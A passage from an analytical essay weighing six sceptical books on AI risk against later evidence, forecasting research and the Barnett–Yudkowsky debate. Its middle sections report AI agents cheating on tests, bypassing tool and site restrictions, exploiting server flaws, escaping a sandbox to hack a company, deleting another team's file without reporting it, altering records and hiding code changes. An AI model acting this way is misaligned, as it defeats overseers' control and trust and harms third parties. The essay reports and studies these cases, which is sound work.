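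Wooldridge also worried about misplaced trust. Curtis reports that he thought conscious, self-aware machines might remain a fantasy for many years, but that people were already relying too heavily on systems that are usually right. Early autonomous cars had fatal accidents when their drivers weren't paying attention. A program for spotting likely criminals failed because it had learned from police mugshots, in which nobody smiles.

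*Ghosts in the machine* (Broad, 2021) summarises Larson as saying that superintelligence is decades away, if it is possible at all, and that there is "no good scientific reason" to believe otherwise. He feared harm from the belief that it is near, because overconfidence in machines lowers people's opinion of human intelligence.

At the end of *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie argued that a machine could learn to tell good from evil at least as reliably as people do, if it could reflect on its own actions by asking what would have happened had it acted differently. They wrote that once someone has built a moral machine, many apocalyptic visions "recede into irrelevance". Their argument does not rule out danger, because someone might build a powerful machine without morals first.

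Marcus has changed his view the most since then. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, although he said he was mainly worried about the wide use of unreliable AI and still did not think superintelligence was close.

The authors gave four main reasons for their verdicts. A dash in the table means the reason was not a main part of the author's case.

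| Authors | Such AI is far off | An intelligent machine would know what people meant | Machines have no drive to dominate | Unreliable present systems matter more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levesque | Yes | Implied | – | Yes |
| Pearl and Mackenzie | – | A related argument about morality | – | – |
| Marcus and Davis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitchell | Yes | Yes, in a newspaper article | – | Yes |
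| Wooldridge | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Larson | Yes | – | In passing | – |

### Such machines are far off

Five of the six books said that dangerous machines were a long way off, mostly because of machines' limits in language and common sense. Machines could not follow a story, explain a picture or hold a conversation, and several authors thought deep learning would not enable them to. Machines can now do most of these things through deep learning, so this argument has lost most of its support.

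Its conclusion could still be true, since nobody has built a machine that matches people at everything. In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, Larson fell back on calling human-level AI "an open question" and pointing out that language models can't drive a car or operate in the natural world, in a passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *Mythic AI is Dangerous*. That is a fair point about general intelligence, but it is less reassuring about danger, because a program that can act only on the internet can still do damage there.

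The belief that advanced AI was far off was also a weak reassurance from the start. In *Human Compatible*, Russell asked whether people would think it too soon to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. The answer depends on whether the time left is longer than the time needed to prepare, and "far off" gives only a rough idea of how long is left.

Levesque thought nobody would make a superintelligent machine by accident, and he also doubted that anyone would find general intelligence worth paying for. He was wrong about the funding, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and investors have put enormous sums into the attempt. He may be right that it won't happen by accident, but the comparison with a moon landing now looks doubtful. Engineers plan every part of a moon rocket, whereas GPT-3 learned to answer pronoun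 puzzles and analogy problems without being trained for either.

### A clever machine would know what people meant

The paper-clip story seems to need a machine that is both brilliant and stupid. To hunt people down for their metal, it would have to predict their actions, find where they were hiding and outwit their armies. A machine that understood people this well would surely realise that the factory's owner didn't want to be turned into paper clips. Marcus made this argument in the same video, adding that machines would need some basic values, such as a rule against harming people.

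Mitchell used a similar argument against Russell in a *New York Times* article in October 2019. Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to lower carbon dioxide levels and does so by eliminating humans. Mitchell found it implausible that a machine could surpass people in general intelligence while lacking the common sense to see what was wrong with this plan.

Five years earlier, Davis (2014) had gone further in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputing Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour would be especially hard to build into a machine. He proposed choosing some admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of. The machine could work out their opinions from their biographies. They had to be dead so that it could not manipulate them into changing their minds.

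Some popular accounts of Bostrom's view were open to this objection. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, describes the danger as coming from "a powerful, wholly nonhuman agent that lacks common sense". If that were the whole danger, giving the machine common sense would remove it.

The capability record supports Marcus, Davis and Mitchell on AI risk by showing that they were wrong about deep learning. Models learned what people usually mean by their requests long before they could run a factory, let alone take over the world. A current model can explain why a factory owner who asks for more paper clips doesn't want anyone hurt. Davis's proposal now looks feasible in one respect, since a model that has read the biographies of admirable people who have died can guess reasonably well what they would have thought.

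But the argument also assumes that a machine which knows what people want will do it. Bostrom had already questioned this in *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine may know its programmers meant something else, but its goal is what they wrote, and knowing their intent gives it no reason to change that goal. Similarly, a student who copies an essay usually knows that the teacher wanted original work.

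Language models learn most of what they know about people's wishes by predicting text, but their behaviour also depends on reinforcement learning, which favours whatever earned a good rating. Suppose honest attempts at a programming task pass an automatic check 40% of the time, while a trick that fools the check passes 90%. Training will then reward the trick more than twice as often as honest work, even if the model could explain why nobody would want it. Developers try to correct for this with better checks and further training, but they can't anticipate every trick.

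Pearl and Mackenzie's argument has the same gap. Moral judgement requires the ability to work out what would have happened if one had acted differently, but a machine with that ability could also use it to work out which lie would succeed.

Levesque has been clearer about this in recent years. In TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, he says that systems' principles, whatever they are, have to "actually guide the behavior", and that it won't be enough for systems to "know the right things" and recite them when asked.

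### Instructions that models understood and broke

Several reports from 2026 give examples. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four things that Claude did during tests and everyday work at the company:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
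- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task within the restrictions and worked around them instead of stopping, which the company calls "persistence". The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data or filling in forms.

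Not all of these cases show that Claude knew better. A model that uses a link shortener to get past a limit has evidently detected the limit, but it may have treated the limit as a technical nuisance instead of a rule. Anthropic thinks clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures. If so, those failures are closer to the old worry about misread instructions, and more common sense might have helped.

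An experiment by the security company Dreadnode, reported in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), separates the two explanations better. Dreadnode gave 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises, each of which required the model to find a hidden piece of text. The models often cheated by searching the web for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. Dreadnode then repeated the exercises with an instruction to solve them legitimately, and again with a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure.

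Explicit instructions cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. This drop of about three quarters suggests that much of the problem was unclear rules, since in a hacking exercise it isn't obvious that looking for leaked answers is against the spirit of the task. The remaining cheating is harder to excuse. Even under the strictest prompt, eight models passed some exercises by cheating, and the extra instructions increased cheating in four models.

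Anthropic found a more serious example when it investigated incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged in its output a greater possibility of real harm. The instructions told it to carry out a cyberattack, so its task conflicted with avoiding harm.

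Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates for a wider range of models. Gray Swan, a security company, keeps its test items private, so models can't have trained on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

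| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, yet it can understand everyday situations: it chose the right explanation for 94% of the short stories in *AbductionBench*. Claude Fable 5.2 is about as capable as Astra but cheated five times as often. Understanding alone therefore does not make a model obedient, and differences in training seem to matter a good deal.

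The same table also gives the optimists some support. One of the world's most capable models cheated least, so greater ability doesn't have to make the problem worse, and developers can evidently get the rate very low on tests like these. The rates probably overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because the scenarios give them an opportunity to do so. But people give agents an enormous number of tasks, and a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases per million tasks.

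It is often unclear what a model "knew" when it cheated. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their behaviour afterwards. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described it as permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. But models also learn in training how to describe their own behaviour, so their answers don't settle what they knew.

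The common-sense argument was right that capable machines would be good at working out what people meant, and this ability probably prevents many accidents like the paper-clip scenario. But the argument gives much less reason to expect that machines will always act on that understanding.

### No drive to dominate

Marcus and Davis noted in *Rebooting AI* that in sixty years computers had shown no malice and no interest in things people fight wars over, such as territory and possessions. Steven Pinker made the best-known statement of this argument. *Superintelligence 12*, a page from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thought people who fear a takeover were projecting the psychology of an aggressive male onto intelligence in general.

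Larson made a similar point more briefly. In the 1921 play *R.U.R.* by Karel Čapek, factory robots rebel and kill almost everyone. Larson joked that these robots, which supposedly had no feelings, got "disgruntled somehow anyway". Broad objected that the play explains why. The robots' makers had altered them to feel pain, to reduce factory accidents.

The progress of GPT-3 and its successors on language tests hardly affects Marcus and Davis's 2019 argument about drives. A model can translate novels and solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 without having any goal beyond giving the next correct answer.

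The usual reply is that a machine could resist control without any drive to dominate. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and access, and harder to reach if someone switches the machine off. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Gray Swan's results, describes a small example from July 2026. A group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The break-in was a way to do well on the test, and nothing about it suggests ambition.

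Anthropic's September findings are somewhat reassuring on this point. Anthropic says that Claude kept trying to solve its assigned exercises, except when it tried to stop altogether. It did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence of what it had done. That behaviour fits a machine with a narrow task and poor restraint much better than one with plans of its own.

Other results fit less well. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models that acted on their own motivations against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model, trying to influence an evaluation or steering a human colleague. The models altered records and hid changes to code. Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate possible dangers, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic had earlier found models resorting to blackmail in invented scenarios, and it has since reported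 substantial progress in preventing that.

Motivations like these could be a side effect of training for something else, much as pain was in Čapek's factory. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research, published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Marcus and Davis could fairly reply that this is nothing like a wish to rule the world. But their argument depends on machines having no motive that could lead them to resist people, and the evidence for that is weaker than it was in 2019.

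### Unreliable present systems matter more

The remaining reason has held up best. Levesque, Marcus and Davis, Mitchell, and Wooldridge all thought the pressing danger was that people would trust flawed systems too much. Later progress has not undermined that warning, since models are still unreliable enough that people have to check their work.

The claim that present harms matter more than the risks of advanced AI is harder to defend. Evidence that today's systems are unreliable shows how serious that problem is, but the comparison also requires an estimate of the risks of advanced AI. All five authors based that estimate partly on their belief that advanced AI was far off. If that belief loses its support, present harms are just as real, but it is no longer clear that they matter more.

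The two dangers have also become harder to separate. When the books came out, an unreliable system usually gave a bad answer, such as a face-recognition program picking out the wrong person. An unreliable AI agent can now delete files or break into a server. Whether that counts as a present fault or an early sign of losing control depends mostly on how much the agent can do.

Levesque's warning about autonomy covers both, and developers have sometimes had to follow it after a model had already misbehaved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Levesque thought autonomy was appropriate for agents with common sense. That test now looks too lenient, because several of the models that broke their instructions in 2026 had a good deal of common sense. Developers also need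 evidence of how an agent behaves when breaking a rule would help it finish the job.

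## How far a wrong capability forecast weakens a verdict on risk

Five of the six books said that dangerous AI was far off, and several of the reasons they gave have since failed. A reader can conclude that the verdict on risk has lost a premise and has to be worked out again without it. A reader can also conclude that the authors were poor judges of AI, so their views on risk deserve less weight whatever reasons they gave. These conclusions need different evidence because the first is about an argument and the second is about a person's judgment.

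### When a premise fails

A failed premise can greatly change a risk estimate, as these invented figures show. Suppose that in 2019 an author saw a 5% chance of advanced AI within 30 years and, if it came, a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe. The risk is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. If the author then raises the first figure to 60% because of language models, the risk becomes 6%.

A second author starts with the same 5% but gives only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, perhaps because machines seem to have no motive to resist people.

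| | Chance of catastrophe if AI arrives | Risk when arrival is 5% likely | Risk when arrival is 60% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author | 10% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Second author | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.06% |

Both risks rise twelvefold. But the first author has gone from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 17 and can hardly go on telling readers not to worry. The second has gone from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,700 and could reasonably keep the old verdict. A failed forecast therefore matters most to an author who was relying on it for most of the reassurance. (Even 0.06% isn't obviously negligible. If the catastrophe killed everyone, it would amount to nearly five million expected deaths.)

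None of the six books gave numbers like these, so readers have to guess from the stated reasons which of the two authors each book resembles. Larson looks more like the first, because he relied mostly on how far off general AI was. Marcus and Davis look more like the second, because they also argued that machines have no drive to dominate and would know what people meant, although those arguments have problems too.

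The 60% figure is only an assumption. A network that resolves pronouns removes one reason for putting the chance of advanced AI at 5%, but the author may have others. It does not show that advanced AI is 60% likely by any date. Someone who also doubted advanced AI because robots are clumsy might raise the chance only to 15%, which would give the first author a risk of 1.5%.

The chance of catastrophe may change too. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to prepare, which raises that chance. If models are better than expected at working out what people want, that probably lowers it. But to cancel a twelvefold rise, the first author would have to cut the 10% to about 0.8%. Halving the 10% would still leave a risk of 3%, six times the original.

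An event described as "far off" can also be more likely than the phrase suggests. If something has a chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to show that a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war adds up to 63.4% over a century, and notes that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. An author who saw a 1% chance of advanced AI each year would probably have called it a distant prospect, yet the chance within 30 years would be 26%.

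### When the author looks like a poor judge

For the second conclusion, suppose a good judge of AI gets about 20% of claims wrong and a poor one about 50%, and a reader thinks an author is equally likely to be either. If the author then gets a claim wrong, the chance that the author is a good judge falls from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%.

Each further miss multiplies the odds that the author is a good judge by 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. After eight misses the odds are 0.4⁸ to 1, a chance of under 0.1%. But this holds only if the misses are independent. If all eight follow from one mistaken assumption, the last seven add almost no evidence, and the chance stays at about 29%, where it was after the first miss.

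The books are much closer to the second case, because nearly all their failed method claims share one assumption.

The estimate of Marcus and Davis's judgment depends heavily on how their claims are counted. Leaving aside the claims that partly held, they made four forecasts that failed and one that held. A correct claim multiplies the odds that they are good judges by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. If the four failures are independent, the chance that they are good judges is about 4%. If the failures count as one, it is 39%, and also counting their five accurate descriptions of 2019 systems raises it to 87%. None of these figures is very reliable, since the claims are not a random sample, but the method isn't a good reason to dismiss Marcus and Davis when its result can range from 4% to 87% depending on the counting.

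Even a very bad forecasting record only removes a source of information about risk, and is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. In this example a poor judge is right half the time, so the chance that the author's next claim is right never falls below 50%. One miss lowers it from 65% to 59%, and eight independent misses lower it to just over 50%. If a premise of the author's argument fails, however, that can raise the estimate of risk itself.

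The calculation also assumes that someone who is good at judging what networks can do is good at judging what those networks would do with power. The second judgment involves motives, safeguards and how people would respond, rather than performance on a task.

### What Tetlock found about confident experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done the best-known research on whether experts deserve this kind of trust. He collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who made forecasts as part of their work, such as economists, political scientists and journalists, then waited to see what happened. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same.

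The better experts differed from the worse ones in how they thought, not in their qualifications or political views. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, after an old line about the hedgehog that knows one big thing. They applied a favourite idea to many subjects and readily called things "certain" or "impossible". The other group, the foxes, drew on many ideas, often said "maybe", and forecast better, though not by much. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, about 15% of the events that experts had given little or no chance happened.

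By this standard, phrases such as Marcus and Davis's "can't even begin" and Larson's "always doomed to fail" should have worried readers when the books came out. Mitchell wrote more like a fox, and none of her claims failed. But Tetlock's 15% figure can't be used to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because his questions were about things like elections and inflation, which change all the time, and nothing like a machine takeover has ever happened. His finding also applies to people who are certain that AI will kill everyone.

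Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* lists several excuses that Tetlock's experts gave when they were wrong. They said that they had nearly been right, that they had made "the right mistake" because it is better to be safe than sorry, or that the questions had not allowed enough time. Almost none of them said that people who had predicted the opposite had nearly been right. Both sides of the AI debate can use these excuses. A sceptic can say that deep learning will hit its limits eventually, and someone who predicted disaster can say that the warning was worth giving anyway.

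Tetlock says it is an exaggeration to read his work as showing that experts know nothing about the future. He and his colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Each score was the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Specialists averaged 0.034 on which countries would become declared nuclear powers, and other forecasters averaged 0.057. Specialists averaged 0.097 on which national borders would change and the others averaged 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance.

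Expertise therefore helped with one slow-moving question in world politics but not with another. If forecasting skill doesn't carry over between border changes and nuclear proliferation, it may not carry over from pronoun puzzles to the behaviour of powerful machines. But Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster over time on the topic where specialists had no advantage at short range. That gives a little support for distrusting long-range verdicts from authors whose short-range forecasts failed. The study was small, with only 34 participants in 1997. They answered quickly, and they had to round many small chances down to zero because the scale was coarse.

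In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock also says that experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. That description fits the six books quite well. Researchers still use Levesque's schemas, Mitchell's concepts and Pearl's ladder to test machines, including machines that the authors did not expect.

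### A tournament about catastrophe

The closest thing to a direct test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from the next few years to the end of the century. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast well and to write explanations that improved others' forecasts. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

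Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of trying to persuade each other did not materially change either group's views.

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute published a summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

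| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong on all four. If the results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so it is safer to count them as roughly one result, which favours their view by about 3 to 1.

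Experts were further off than superforecasters about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Specialists may expect more from the technology they study, and AI happened to be the one that exceeded expectations. The same tendency could make them expect more danger from AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

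The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their views on risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast the first three years well were not clearly more or less worried than people who had forecast them badly.

This is only weak evidence that there is no link. Luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions, and the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so the test could have missed a real link. The score also appears to have combined questions about AI with questions on subjects such as hydrogen prices. A better test would compare accuracy on the AI questions alone with views on AI risk, and would need many more AI questions than have been resolved so far. Still, if being wrong about language models made a person's view of AI risk worthless, we would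 expect some sign of a link here, and there was none.

Being right in the short term was not very impressive, because individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Neither rule is much use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and short-range questions that can stand in for long-range ones are hard to find.

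More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he has, both groups will have been far off again, but that still would not show who was right about the danger.

### One theory behind both judgments

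Critics of the sceptics can argue that one theory produced both the capability forecast and the verdict on risk, which is a better argument than a general appeal to track records. Levesque, Marcus and Davis, and Larson believed that networks learn patterns without the knowledge that makes sense of them. That belief led them to expect that networks would not learn to read or converse, and it was a large part of why they thought dangerous machines were far off. The failure of the first prediction weakened the theory and everything they had derived from it.

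This argument doesn't require showing that skill carries over from one subject to another. Because the eight failures share one assumption as their cause, they are weak evidence about Marcus and Davis's general judgment but strong evidence against that assumption. They therefore also weaken the timeline that rests on it.

A wrong capability forecast weakens a verdict on risk only where the verdict relies on the theory behind the forecast. Pearl and Mackenzie's hope for moral machines did not depend on AI being far off, and neither did the warning about people trusting unreliable systems.

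People who feared AI also misjudged its capabilities, which is the best argument against rejecting someone's verdict on risk because of a wrong capability forecast. Russell expected language to need a conceptual breakthrough, and many researchers in Grace's surveys who saw a real chance of catastrophe belonged to a group whose forecast dates were too late. Disqualifying people from having a view on risk because they misjudged language models would exclude almost everyone who wrote about AI in 2019.

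A mistake helps a reader choose between two camps only if it was more common in one of them. If 80% of the sceptics and 80% of the worried underestimated language models, learning that a particular author did so gives no reason to favour either camp. If the figures were 80% and 60%, it would shift the odds against the sceptics by a third. Nobody has measured the real figures. The sceptics' strongest statements went further than Russell's, so the figures may differ, but probably not by much.

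Although equal errors are a good reason to give the two camps' judgement equal weight, the same mistake affects their verdicts differently. Russell guessed that superintelligent AI was about eighty years away and thought people should start preparing anyway. If it comes sooner, his warning becomes more urgent. The sceptics' reassurance depended on slow progress, so faster progress weakens it.

Finding people who predicted the success of language models would be more informative. In late 2021, Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, discussed whether GPT-3 counted against Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence" for a rival view held by Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction, but he said it was not enough to change his mind. That is a fair way to treat a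 rival's success, though it leaves open how many such successes would have been enough.

### Barnett's challenge to the people who feared AI

The argument from a failed premise can also work against people who fear AI. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), Matthew Barnett applied it to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who he thought should be more optimistic because of GPT-4.

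MIRI's older writing has many stories about wishes that go wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true without keeping her safe. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

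Barnett interpreted these stories as describing two separate problems. The first is to write a function that a computer can use to rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The second is to make an AI care about those ratings. GPT-4 could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones when asked, and it generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He concluded that the first problem was easier than MIRI had suggested. He repeatedly said he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand human values, or claiming that GPT-4 cared about them.

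Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part had always been shaping what the machine wants. In his view, the stories about wishes show how much detail developers would have to get into a machine's preferences, and being able to predict that detail does not give a machine those preferences. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

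Another commenter made the best case that MIRI had been wrong about something. Everyone agreed, the commenter wrote, that Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to understand people, but he had expected machines to grasp human concepts only after they became superintelligent, or very slightly before. Bensinger has conceded much of this. Barnett quotes him as saying that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general science, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky had also replied "Well said" to someone who wrote in 2010 that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

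That is close to the sceptics' mistake, because both sides treated ordinary language as one of the last things a machine would master. The sceptics concluded that machines that couldn't read were far from dangerous, while Barnett suspects MIRI concluded that by the time machines could read, it would be too late to use that ability to make them safe.

The replies also disputed how useful GPT-4's judgement is. One commenter pointed out that a short program could dial a random phone number and get a stranger's opinion on what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves any of the problem. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision and use all the information that system has. Their view is more convincing, but only if the system acts on the model's answer.

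The harder the second problem is, the less Barnett's evidence should matter. Suppose that a catastrophe follows if developers fail at either problem, and that the two failures are independent. To use invented numbers again, someone who thought each failure 50% likely would put the risk at 75%. If GPT-4 led them to think the first failure was only 10% likely, the risk would fall to 55%. If they had instead thought the second failure 90% likely, the same change would lower the risk only from 95% to 91%. Yudkowsky and Barnett could therefore agree about what GPT-4 can do and still disagree about how reassuring that is.

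Barnett was right that a machine that follows rough instructions sensibly is evidence against the older stories, at least as descriptions of the machines people have built. The harder question, as Yudkowsky argued, is what a machine will do with its understanding. The models that broke restrictions in 2026 are better evidence on this question than anything available in 2023.

One participant in the discussion argued that the rise of deep learning was bad news overall, because nobody understands in detail how a network reaches its answers, and that the models' grasp of English made up for only a little of this. If that is right, developments in AI since 2019 have eased the old worry that machines would misunderstand what people tell them, but worsened the one about systems too opaque to check.

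A year later, Barnett stood by the content of the post but agreed with a reviewer who had called it "important but not well executed". He blamed his careless wording for some of the confusion. One reviewer was more critical of the replies and suggested that middle-aged people find it hard to notice that they have changed their minds.

Vojta Kovarik was one of the few people in the discussion who said what would change their minds. He accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that this would last in more powerful ones. Those models might also care about other things, misapply what they had learned in new situations, or stop behaving well under much stronger pressure to reach a goal. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without adding separate filters to catch bad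 requests and answers. That would test whether a model's good behaviour holds up, which language benchmark scores can't show.
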